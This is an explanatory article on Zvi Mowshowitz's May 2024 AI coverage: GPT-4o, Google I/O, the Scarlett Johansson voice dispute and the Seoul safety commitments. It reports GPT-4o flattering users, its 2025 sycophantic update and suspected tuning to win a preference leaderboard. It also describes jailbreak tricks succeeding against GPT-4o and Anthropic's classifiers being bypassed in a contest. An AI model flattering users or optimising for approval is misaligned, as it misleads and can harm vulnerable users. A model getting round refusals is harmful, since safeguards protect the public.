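# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI roundups of May 2024: GPT-4o, Google I/O and the Seoul summit

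## The newsletter, the GPT-4o launch and Google I/O

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, mainly covers artificial intelligence. He told Patrick McKenzie in *Bet on it* that he spent about ten years playing the card game Magic: The Gathering and writing about it for a living, then went into sports betting, a medical start-up that failed and a job at the trading firm Jane Street. He began posting about COVID in 2020, and the posts became weekly. As the pandemic wound down, he joked that weekly AI posts should replace them, and readers agreed.

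Mowshowitz says he publishes about five posts a week. One is a long numbered roundup, and most of the others cover a single subject that needs more room. The roundup opens with "mundane utility", his phrase for the ordinary practical usefulness of AI, as opposed to its transformative or catastrophic potential. Later parts turn to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. He welcomes AI's practical usefulness and has worried about existential risk since about 2007.

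His coverage of the events of May 2024 ran across these posts:

- *GPT-4o My and Google I/O Day*, about 16 May
- *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson*, 22 May
- *AI #65: I Spy With My AI*, 23 May, a weekly issue that put off eight topics, the Seoul summit among them
- *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge*, 27 May, on an interpretability paper from the AI company Anthropic
- *AI #66: Oh to Be Less Online*, 30 May, the next weekly issue

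### GPT-4o and the case for progress without more intelligence

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Before GPT-4o, spoken conversations with ChatGPT used three models in sequence. The first turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and the third read the reply aloud. With GPT-4, this took 5.4 seconds on average, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), and the process kept only the words, losing tone, background noise and who was speaking. GPT-4o is a multimodal model, which means it takes in or produces more than one kind of data. OpenAI trained a single network on text, sound and images together, and it replied aloud in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as people reply in conversation.

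OpenAI said only that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo, its previous best model, on English text and code. The new model did better in other languages and also cost less to use in them, because its new tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces, or tokens, that a model reads) produced fewer tokens. A sample greeting shrank from 145 tokens to 33 in Gujarati and from 27 to 24 in English. Developers using the API, the interface through which their software calls the model, paid half the GPT-4 Turbo price and got answers twice as fast. Free ChatGPT users, who had been using GPT-3.5, got some access to GPT-4o. The voice feature was not ready at launch, so OpenAI released text and image input with text output that day and promised the rest over the following weeks.

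Mowshowitz thought the price, the speed and the free tier were the big news, partly because anyone could check them. He guessed that OpenAI's costs had fallen by far more than half, since it could now afford to give the model away and collect data from free users. He also expected public opinion of AI to shift once millions of people had used something better than GPT-3.5.

"This is the kind of AI progress I can get behind," Mowshowitz wrote of GPT-4o. He reasoned that the worst dangers come from more intelligent models, and GPT-4o mostly added senses, speed and convenience to intelligence that already existed. People would get more use out of AI while existential risk stayed roughly where it was. A weakness in this argument, which Mowshowitz did not pursue, is that a cheap and popular product also pays for the next, smarter model. James Miller, whom he quoted, came close to this point. Miller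 took the free service as a sign that OpenAI could keep costs down, and so that the replacement of most knowledge workers was a little nearer.

Mowshowitz was relaxed about GPT-4o's safety. OpenAI tests its models under its Preparedness Framework, which covers cybersecurity, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. GPT-4o scored Low on everything except persuasion, where it scored Medium. A model's overall rating is its highest category score, so GPT-4o was rated Medium, the highest level at which OpenAI allows release. Mowshowitz found this believable and called the chance of catastrophe minimal, but he wanted more openness about the testing, as did others. At launch, a commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI releases GPT-4o* complained that OpenAI had not published even a summary scorecard, which it had committed to do. The announcement now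 includes one, dated 8 May.

The one danger Mowshowitz picked out was persuasion. A model that hears tone of voice and sees faces could read people's emotions at scale, and companies might base decisions on those readings or use them to influence people. He thought the jump in persuasiveness "might not be small", and considered it a problem to deal with when it happens. He liked OpenAI's plan to release one modality at a time, but doubted that it would reveal much, because people take time to work out what a new ability is good for.

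### Did OpenAI tune the model to win Chatbot Arena?

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by having users choose between two anonymous answers. OpenAI had been testing GPT-4o there for weeks under the name "gpt2", according to the same thread, and at launch it had the highest score. On standard benchmarks it was mostly only a little better than GPT-4 Turbo, and on a reading test called DROP it was a little worse. Mowshowitz wondered why users liked it so much more than these results would suggest.

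Arena scores at the time were Elo scores, borrowed from chess. A model that leads another by d points is expected to win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them. William Fedus of OpenAI pointed out that the difficulty of the questions limits how large the gap can get. If both models answer a question perfectly, or the user cannot tell which answer is wrong, the user votes on style.

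Suppose, as an invented example, that only a fifth of questions are hard enough to separate two models. A newcomer that wins all of those and splits the rest evenly gets 60 percent of the votes and leads by about 70 points, which is the most it can gain from ability alone. A second newcomer has no extra ability, so it splits the hard questions evenly, but it wins 60 percent of the easy ones because voters prefer its manner. It gets 58 percent of the votes and leads by about 56 points, so the two newcomers look almost the same on the leaderboard.

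Mowshowitz granted that Fedus's point might mean GPT-4o was better than its score. He added that users do ask harder questions as models improve, though much of what people want to know is not hard. But he thought it might also mean that OpenAI had trained the model on simple user approval and got one that would "seem stronger than it is."

He had two kinds of evidence for it, riddles and private tests. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because "he is my son", and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. People changed the wording so that the surgeon was plainly the boy's father, and GPT-4o still answered that the surgeon was his mother. The AI researcher who goes by davidad called this a weakness of GPT-4o specifically, and showed other models getting such questions right. In the private tests, Sully Omarr, a developer, spent an hour running variations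 of one prompt and reported that GPT-4 Turbo passed 50 times out of 50 while GPT-4o failed about 35. Another user objected that Omarr had presumably written his prompts to suit the older model. The objection was fair, and Omarr was already rewriting the prompts. After four days, though, he still rated GPT-4o below the older model and complained of silly mistakes, especially with tools.

All of this is weak evidence. A model can fail an altered riddle because it saw the original thousands of times in training, even if the Arena had no influence on it. Mowshowitz himself said that any new model would be worse at something.

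Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had a more flattering explanation. He credited the gains almost entirely to better post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. Scale AI sold data for this stage. In *AI #65*, Mowshowitz was suspicious. He now thought OpenAI had probably made the model smaller to make it fast, and that it won in the Arena because the post-training had aimed at winning there. Both men attributed the improvement to post-training, but they disagreed about whether it made the model more capable or just more likeable, and a preference vote is poor evidence on that question.

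The same issue said that GPT-4o may also have done well with voters because it refused fewer requests. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, had tried 50 harmful requests with common tricks for getting around a model's refusals, and found that the tricks worked more often on GPT-4o than on earlier OpenAI models. Mowshowitz was not very worried about the direct consequences, because he thought a GPT-4-level model could not do anything very dangerous, but he minded that OpenAI had not said whether it had loosened the safeguards on purpose.

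### Flattery, and what came of it

Mowshowitz wrote that the voice demos literally made him shudder. He disliked GPT-4o's fake chuckle at a father's joke and its congratulations to a user for hailing a taxi. (The actress Scarlett Johansson soon protested about one of the voices, Sky.) His most serious complaint was about a maths lesson in which GPT-4o helped the son of Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy, with a right-angled triangle. Mowshowitz thought the student seemed lost and GPT-4o praised him for mumbling through. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, noticed that it also interrupted the boy while he was thinking and referred to a "side alpha" when alpha was an angle.

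Mowshowitz presumed the gushing was there because people like it and it scores well in the Arena. Custom instructions might turn it off, but hardly anybody uses them.

A year later OpenAI ran into this problem on a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a new reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Reward signals are used in training to make a model produce some answers more often than others. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

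This is close to the mechanism Mowshowitz had described, down to the yes-or-no feedback. OpenAI released the update because trials with a small number of users went well, even though some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. It later called that the wrong decision. The episode shows that the worry was about a real problem, but not that anything similar explains the May 2024 model's Arena rank, since OpenAI described the thumbs signal as an addition in April 2025.

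Mowshowitz did not foresee how attached people would become to GPT-4o. He thought of false warmth as an irritant and a waste of time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and subscribers protested until it came back. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). By then the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database. The entry presents the lawsuits as the reason for the retirement, while OpenAI's notice cited low usage and improvements to newer models.

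In October 2026, some users were still campaigning for OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that people could run the model themselves, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. OpenAI was about to switch off the original May 2024 version for developers on 23 October. It will switch off the later versions on 14 January 2027, according to its retirement schedule.

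### How long to wait for GPT-5

For some people, what mattered most was that GPT-4o was not GPT-5. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, argued that OpenAI would have shown GPT-5 if it had it. In *GPT-4o hot take*, he concluded that the company had turned to new features because it did not know how to make another big leap. He wrote that every day without a GPT-5-level model from anyone was evidence of diminishing returns.

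Mowshowitz accepted the logic but disputed the size of the effect. Evidence should change a belief only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3, so even if progress was continuing as before, nobody should have expected GPT-5 after only 14 months. Its absence was therefore almost no evidence of a plateau, though it would be strong evidence after three years. He added that OpenAI might have a stronger model and be holding it back because it needed months of tuning and safety tests, was expensive to run, or would give competitors answers to train their own models on. A cheaper GPT-4 may also have been the better business. He conceded that the turn toward features made a plateau somewhat more likely, while the gains in speed and cost made one less likely.

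Then he did something that commentators rarely do, and wrote down in advance how much he would change his mind and when. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, his timetable compares with events like this:

| Months after GPT-4 | Mowshowitz's rule | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (September 2024) | Up to here, update very little | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 |
| 24 (March 2025) | Large update, growing from here | GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 |
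| 29 (August 2025) | Update still growing | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 |
| 36 (March 2026) | Presume a serious problem | GPT-5 already seven months old |

How well his rule held up depends on what counts as a "5-level" model. If only the name counts, the first was GPT-5, which arrived five months into the period when he had said he would be growing doubtful and seven months before he would have presumed something was wrong. Anyone following his rule would have become more pessimistic in the spring of 2025 and had to reverse in the summer. But o1 arrived right at the 18-month mark. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and it was much stronger than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming. Someone who counted o1 as the next level never had to make the large update.

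Marcus was partly right about one approach. OpenAI built GPT-4.5, a much bigger model, in the older way, with more data and computing power and no long reasoning. Many users found it underwhelming for its price, and OpenAI withdrew it from the API within months. But the results of OpenAI's next approach contradicted his wider conclusion that the field might have reached diminishing returns. OpenAI now plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in its place.

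### Google's long list

Google held the main event of its developer conference, I/O, on 14 May, the day after OpenAI's launch. Mowshowitz complained that the presentation was hard to follow, made his own list, and summed it up as everything except a smarter model. Four items on it matter most:

- Project Astra, an early version of an assistant that watches through a phone's camera and talks about what it sees. In the demo it remembered where the user had left her glasses.
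- Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast model at $0.35 per million tokens of input. He estimated that it would cost about 10 percent less in typical use than Claude Haiku, Anthropic's cheap model.
- A context window of two million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro, in private preview. The context window is the amount of material a model can take in at once, and he had already hit the limit of Google's note-taking tool with his own posts.
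- AI Overviews, answers that a model writes and Google places above the ordinary search results. These were already live.

In his first post, Mowshowitz could not say who had won the week. OpenAI had a model that people could use and Google had announced more, but much of what both companies showed was still only a demo. A week later, in *AI #65*, he decided that OpenAI had won the "presentation war", getting far more attention than any difference between the products could justify. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert took a similar view in Interconnects' *OpenAI chases Her*, attributing OpenAI's success in the media almost entirely to style. Mowshowitz judged from the videos that Astra responded about as fast as GPT-4o, but Lambert wrote that Gemini was still much slower, based on a close look and on what people who had been there said.

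AI Overviews then publicly recommended adding glue to pizza so the cheese would stick, advice that came from an old joke on Reddit, and listed "applum" as a fruit. In *AI #66*, Mowshowitz found this very funny and mostly Google's own fault. He blamed the combination of running a search, letting a model pick from whatever came back, including jokes, and having to respond almost instantly at very low cost, which left no time to check the answer. He did not blame language models in general, since he could not remember ChatGPT being this stupid and the Gemini chatbot was not producing these answers.

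Mowshowitz proposed doing the second check in advance. Google could collect every question asked more than a set number of times, have Gemini check the stored answers for nonsense, and correct the bad ones. Someone who invented a new question could still get an absurd reply, but ordinary users would rarely see one. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had suggested the same thing with human checkers. Either version should catch the advice to put glue on pizza, which any decent model can recognize as wrong. It would be less effective against wrong dates or doses, because they look plausible, and people act on those mistakes.

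Mowshowitz disagreed with those who wanted Google to take down AI Overviews. He argued that silly examples do not show how often the feature is wrong, and that some of the worst, such as advice to jump off a bridge, were fake. He tried to estimate the error rate by searching absurd questions written by GPT-4o, but Google showed no AI Overview for any of them. So he still did not know the error rate, and his own case for keeping the feature depended on it too.

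Google left it up, and at the end of May 2024 announced that it had cut back on satire and forum posts as sources for the answers, since the jokes had come from there. By the next I/O, in May 2025, it was planning much larger changes to Search. Liz Reid, the head of Search, told Platformer in *At Google I/O, everything is changing and normal and scary and chill* that the search results page "was a construct", a product of how the web used to work. Astra's camera conversations had also reached the public by then, as part of the Gemini app, and that month Google made them free on Android phones and iPhones.

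## The dispute over Scarlett Johansson's voice

In OpenAI's demo of GPT-4o, the model spoke in a voice named Sky, which reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson. In Spike Jonze's 2013 film *Her*, Johansson voices an operating system that a lonely man falls in love with. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called *Her* his favourite film, and he posted the single word "her" on X on the day of the demo.

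A week later Johansson revealed that Altman had tried to hire her. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), which the company expanded on 22 May in response to the dispute.

- 10 May 2023: casting directors working for OpenAI put out a call for voice actors and get over 400 submissions in under a week.
- June and July 2023: the five chosen actors record in San Francisco.
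- 11 September 2023: Altman talks to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice. She declines a week later.
- 25 September 2023: OpenAI releases the five voices in ChatGPT, Sky among them.
- 10 May 2024: Altman contacts her team and asks her to reconsider. (Johansson says this was two days before the demo, which would make it 11 May.)
- 13 May 2024: OpenAI demonstrates GPT-4o, and Altman posts "her".
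- 19 May 2024: OpenAI pauses Sky, after two letters from Johansson's lawyers.
- 20 May 2024: Johansson publishes her statement.

In her statement, published in NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024), Johansson said Altman had told her that her voice would be "comforting to people" who were uneasy about AI. She declined for personal reasons. After the second approach, OpenAI released the demo before the two sides could talk. She said her closest friends could not tell Sky from her, and that OpenAI "reluctantly" withdrew the voice after her lawyers asked exactly how it was made. She also called for legislation.

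Altman replied that OpenAI had cast Sky's actress before it contacted Johansson and had never meant the voice to resemble hers. He apologized for not communicating better. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told NPR that she had had to listen to Johansson's voice to see what people were talking about.

### The charge that OpenAI lied

Mowshowitz did not believe OpenAI's account. In *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson* he accused the company of "lying its ass off", and he listed the facts he thought would hold even if everything else it said were true. Altman asked Johansson to be the voice because of *Her*, and she said no. OpenAI made a voice that most people thought sounded like her, and kept calling the likeness a coincidence. Altman posted "her". The company asked her again without telling her about Sky, and two days later launched Sky in a presentation that everyone compared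 to the film.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, had just resigned, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*. Vox had also revealed exit agreements that barred former employees from criticizing the company for life and stripped them of equity they had already earned if they did. Altman had apologized and promised to drop the equity clause. After that week, Mowshowitz was not inclined to accept that the voice's resemblance to Johansson's was a coincidence.

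He also caught OpenAI in a conflict with its own advice. On 29 March 2024 it had published a post about synthetic voices, which recommended that any broad release come with a "no-go voice list" to block voices "too similar to prominent figures". Mowshowitz thought Johansson would have been the first name on such a list, politicians aside. (He asked GPT-4o, which put her somewhere in the top 100, and between 10th and 20th once he had explained the context.)

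This is his best argument, because it does not depend on what anyone at OpenAI intended. A list of this kind blocks a voice for being too close to a famous one, even if the resemblance is unintended. OpenAI had also been warned. Nitasha Tiku, a reporter at The Washington Post, told an OpenAI executive in September 2023 that Sky sounded like Johansson and asked whether that was deliberate. He said no. Her newspaper mentioned the similarity when the voices came out, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) recalled. OpenAI kept Sky for eight months and then put it at the centre of its biggest launch of the year.

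### What the record supports

Mowshowitz's post gets several details wrong, and the errors all make OpenAI look worse. He wrote that Altman posted "her" two days after "being turned down again", but Johansson refused Altman only once, in September. He also wrote that Altman posted it just before the presentation, while Jones (2024), in *Developers criticize OpenAI for disabling the AI voice for ChatGPT*, wrote that Altman did so shortly afterwards.

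More importantly, he described Sky as a voice that OpenAI had created for GPT-4o, although people had been using it since September 2023. His own post quotes Tiku's story about hearing it then. His list also says that OpenAI made the voice after Johansson refused. According to OpenAI's timeline, the actress who voiced Sky had finished recording before Altman first spoke to Johansson, so Sky cannot have been made to replace Johansson after she refused. It could still have been an earlier attempt at the same idea, if somebody at OpenAI wanted a voice like the one in *Her* and the company later tried to hire Johansson herself.

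The best evidence against that came from Tiku's Washington Post article, *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, which appeared around the same time as Mowshowitz's post. The casting flier asked for non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices, and did not ask for a Johansson soundalike. The actress's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to her client. The newspaper listened to short recordings of the actress's first voice test, and her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, said Murati alone made the decisions about the voices and Altman was travelling for much of the casting.

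Mowshowitz had complained that OpenAI's statements avoided four questions: whether it cast the actress because she sounded like Johansson, whether she was trying to sound like Johansson, whether OpenAI altered the recordings to make them sound more like her, and whether it trained on Johansson's own voice. (He assumed it had not trained on her voice.) The recordings are good evidence on the last three questions, at least for the 2023 version of Sky. The evidence on the first is thinner, because OpenAI supplied the documents and nobody outside the company can know what its staff were thinking when they picked the actress. In *'Sky' Speaks!*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler reasonably judged that the records made OpenAI's case "for now".

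The records also contain little about the demo. The GPT-4o version of Sky was new, and OpenAI says its actors had done extra work for the new voice features. Much of what reminded people of *Her* was the flirting and giggling, which Mowshowitz disliked. A voice test from 2023 cannot show whether OpenAI was thinking of the film when it made the model behave that way.

Mowshowitz reviewed OpenAI's troubles again later in May and did not change his verdict. He repeated the same facts and remarked that the company's executives were still claiming coincidence.

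### Are 400 auditions enough to find a double?

Mowshowitz anticipated the defence that OpenAI had simply hired an actress with that voice. He argued that a company can get very close to Johansson's voice without training on it, by listening to enough women of similar age and accent and keeping the best match. He wrote that "auditioning 400 voices for 5 slots is more than enough". He also asked GPT-4o how many professional actresses he would need to try if they knew who the target was, and it guessed that the first would have a 50 to 80 percent chance of success.

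For NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), researchers at Arizona State University used AI models to compare the demo voice, Sky, with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98 percent of the others, though Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's were often closer still. The researchers estimated that Sky and Johansson had vocal tracts of identical length, but found Sky slightly higher, less breathy and more expressive. They concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". Another expert found no match, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024).

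If 2 percent of professional actresses sound as much like Johansson as Sky does, and all 400 applicants were women, the pool would contain about eight soundalikes. The first assumption is rough, since the laboratory measured closeness to Sky and not to Johansson, and the second is generous. The chance of at least one soundalike would be 1 − 0.98^400, or over 99.9 percent, so Mowshowitz is right that someone who searched the whole pool for one would find one.

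But OpenAI says the casting directors cut the applicants to 14 on their own, then cut the list again before OpenAI heard anyone. If 2 percent of actresses sound like Johansson, the chance that a group of 14 includes at least one soundalike is 1 − 0.98^14, or about 25 percent. So the argument from 400 auditions holds only if the casting directors were also looking for a voice like Johansson's, and the Post's interviews and documents suggest that they were not. A 25 percent chance of an accidental match is not small, particularly when the brief asks for warmth and charisma, which Johansson's voice has.

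Even so, his argument shows that a law forbidding only training on a celebrity's recordings would leave a gap. A company could cast an actor with nearly the same voice, and an outsider would have great difficulty proving that it had been looking for a soundalike.

### Midler, Waits and the actress's own voice

Mowshowitz wrote that he was not a lawyer, but he answered "Oh yes" when asking whether Johansson could win in court. He relied on two cases about singers.

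In the 1980s Ford wanted Bette Midler to sing one of her songs in a car commercial. When she refused, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told the singer to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Ford had permission to use the song and did not use Midler's name or picture, but a federal appeals court ruled for Midler in 1988. It held that when a singer's distinctive voice is widely known and "deliberately imitated in order to sell a product", the seller has taken something that belongs to the singer. The judges stated that they were not ruling every imitation in an advertisement unlawful. The Wikipedia summary that Mowshowitz quoted leaves out this limit, which makes the ruling sound broader than it was.

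Tom Waits won $2.475 million from Frito-Lay and its advertising agency in 1990. The agency's copywriter had listened repeatedly to Waits's song "Step Right Up" while preparing a Doritos commercial, and the agency hired a singer whose stage act included an imitation of Waits. Its supervisors worried about the likeness and consulted a lawyer, who advised caution, but they went ahead. The jury protected Waits's voice, as the court had protected Midler's, and also found that the commercial falsely implied that Waits endorsed the product. An appeals court upheld nearly all of the award in 1992.

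In both cases somebody set out to imitate a particular singer, and the evidence for it was plain. If the actress who voiced Sky was using her own voice and nobody had mentioned Johansson to her, most of that evidence is missing. Mowshowitz doubted that this would protect OpenAI in front of a hostile jury. An older case about appearance gives him some support. In 1984 a New York court stopped a Christian Dior advertisement that used a lookalike of Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, even though the woman was showing her own face, but in that case the advertiser had gone looking for a lookalike.

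Lawyers and industry figures also differed. Mitch Glazier, head of the record labels' trade association, told the Post that Johansson might have a strong case and compared it with Midler's. His members have an interest in strong rights over voices. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, said a jury would first have to decide whether listeners could identify Sky as Johansson. He thought Altman's post and his approaches to her would hurt OpenAI. If the likeness was unintended, the company would have to explain why Altman approached her again days before the launch.

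Some people thought Johansson should have no case. One reader commented under the post that anyone who finds a real actor with a similar voice should be free to use it, and even to profit from the association with the film, because "you can't own any resemblance". Ben Parry, an AI researcher outside OpenAI, warned on the company's forum that people would start demanding the removal of other voices because of subjective similarities. The other actress has the most to lose from such demands. She said that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson, and that the backlash sometimes felt personal because "it's just my natural voice". A right that let Johansson block every similar voice would limit where this woman could work. Mowshowitz's test was whether a company is appropriating someone's identity, and especially whether it is trying to fool people. Under that test the actress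 could still take most jobs, but the case again depends on OpenAI's intentions.

Johansson had not sued when the Post's report appeared. Berger (2024) reported in *Black Widow Scarlett Johansson bites back* that she was still speaking out about unregulated AI that July, when she said Altman would make a good Marvel villain.

Lawmakers were already moving in the direction Johansson wanted. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's identifiable voice, whether recorded or simulated. US senators introduced the NO FAKES Act that month, with OpenAI's support, and reintroduced it in April 2025. The bill would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue state-law claims against Lovo, which they accused of selling clones of their voices, but dismissed most of their federal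 claims. These measures fit voice cloning much better than they fit Sky, which OpenAI made from another woman's voice with her consent.

### The Big Rule Adjustment

Mowshowitz wanted to be able to rent an AI version of Johansson's voice if she chose to offer one, with most or all of the money going to her. He was concerned about what happens to rules in general when AI makes things easy, and he called the response he thought necessary the Big Rule Adjustment.

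Mowshowitz argued that many laws and customs work only because breaking them takes effort. For example, a determined person can make good money by opening one credit card after another for the sign-up offers. Banks tolerate this because it is tedious, and most people who could do it well have better uses for their time. If software could do it for everyone, the losses would have no natural limit, and the banks would have to change the offers. The opposite problem arises with rules that people break all the time and the authorities seldom enforce. He thought that if AI caught every violation, ordinary life would become impossible, so those rules would need loosening or milder penalties.

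Voices are a case of the first kind. Frito-Lay's agency had to find a singer and pay him to record one commercial. A company with a synthetic voice can make it say anything to millions of people at almost no extra cost. Sky is a weaker example, since OpenAI spent five months on casting and recording and paid its actors well. Cheap cloning from a short sample is a better one, and Mowshowitz said the tools for it were already public and nobody could take them back.

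A reader on LessWrong found this hard to reconcile with the more familiar position that AI needs no special rules and the authorities should apply existing ones consistently. Mowshowitz had partly answered this by saying that OpenAI's conduct was illegal under existing law but that the general case needed new rules. For voices, he was content to wait, see what went wrong and adjust, because the damage would be limited. He did not think this approach would work for technologies that could do far more harm and would be just as hard to take back.

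## The Seoul summit and company safety frameworks

Mowshowitz wrote almost nothing about the AI Seoul Summit, which took place on 21 and 22 May 2024. In *AI #65*, published the day after it ended, he put it on a list of eight matters he had not had time for:

- a report on AI policy from Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate
- a claim by Tyler Cowen about the AI safety movement
- the Seoul summit
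- Anthropic's new interpretability paper
- a new safety framework from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory
- OpenAI's model spec, its description of how its models should behave
- most of the continuing trouble at OpenAI
- a few miscellaneous papers and reports

Mowshowitz guessed that at least six of these eight topics would get their own posts, and that Seoul and the miscellaneous papers would not. He described the summit as "Remarkably quiet all around" and pointed to one thing that had happened there. A week later he had finished three of the topics, but not Seoul. His coverage of the summit stayed thin. When he reviewed Google DeepMind's framework in June, he did not mention the summit, although Google DeepMind (2024) had offered the framework as a contribution to the summit's discussions.

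Cowen, an economist and blogger, announced on 21 May that people would remember May 2024 as the month the AI safety movement died. Mowshowitz replied that the timing could hardly have been worse, since several safety efforts had made progress that week. He wrote a full response but shelved it and published a short summary instead.

On the day Cowen made his claim, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Mowshowitz skipped the summit, but his views on its main result are easy to find because he wrote a good deal about safety frameworks that spring.

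### What the companies promised

According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the meeting, partly online, as a smaller follow-up to the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments issued a Seoul Declaration on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and ministers from 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds.

The companies signed a separate voluntary document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The policy database AGORA has the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

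The commitments have three "outcomes", and most of the substance is in the first, on managing risk. Companies must assess their most capable models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose those thresholds, and monitor how close each model comes to them. They must also describe in advance what they will do if a model crosses one. If they cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

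The second outcome is internal accountability, which means assigning people and money to the job. The third is transparency. Companies must report publicly on how they are doing all this, unless reporting would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They must also explain what part outsiders play in checking them.

A promise not to build a dangerous model is strong, but each company sets its own thresholds, judges for itself whether it has crossed them, and faces no penalty under the agreement for breaking the promise. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. The promise's value therefore depends on the frameworks and on whether anybody reads them.

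Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety. Part of him thought the Seoul pledge was amazing, the best available short of every company adopting one specific policy. But he thought a company could publish a basically meaningless safety framework without anyone noticing, because people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies were following them. He also regretted that the pledge did not cover models that scheme against their developers, or the risks of using a model inside the company before release.

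There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to let government testers examine models before release. Three had not provided that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Anthropic's policy and the next risk level

Anthropic had published the first of these frameworks, its responsible scaling policy, in September 2023. It sorts models by AI Safety Level, or ASL. In May 2024 all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2. A model that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks would need the stricter ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic promised to pause training or deployment if it did not have them ready.

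That month Anthropic published its reflections on how the policy was working, and Mowshowitz went through them in *AI #65*. He approved of most of it and thanked Anthropic for keeping the public informed. He sympathized with the company's reluctance to make binding commitments while things were changing so fast, but thought it should word the commitments carefully so that they allowed the right kinds of change.

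Mowshowitz thought tests based on question-and-answer datasets were easy to run but a poor measure of real danger, so he would use them only as a sanity check. He thought trials with human volunteers and automated tests of what a model can do on its own were both useful. He found expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous behaviour out of the model, the most informative, and thought that a company that skipped it was not really testing.

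Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's plan for ASL-3 made him "sigh and frown". The company intended to layer several safeguards: training the model to refuse, running classifiers (smaller models that flag attempts at misuse), collecting incident reports, and patching each new trick as users discovered it. He argued that such layers should already work if they were going to work later, but that every major model, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus, could still be talked into anything with well-known tricks that nobody had fixed.

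Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic name one thing Claude must never do, open a prediction market on how long the rule would last, and offer a prize for breaking it. In February 2025 the company ran a similar public contest to test new classifiers, and four participants got past every level within about a week. The classifiers still stopped most people for days, which was much better than anything available in May 2024 could do.

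Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic was short of time. He cited a prediction market that gave a 25 percent chance of ASL-3 by the end of 2024, and a comment by Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, who gave "maybe 50% odds" of it within six to nine months. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. That was almost exactly a year after *AI #65* and at least three months after the end of the period Clinton gave. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed the protections.

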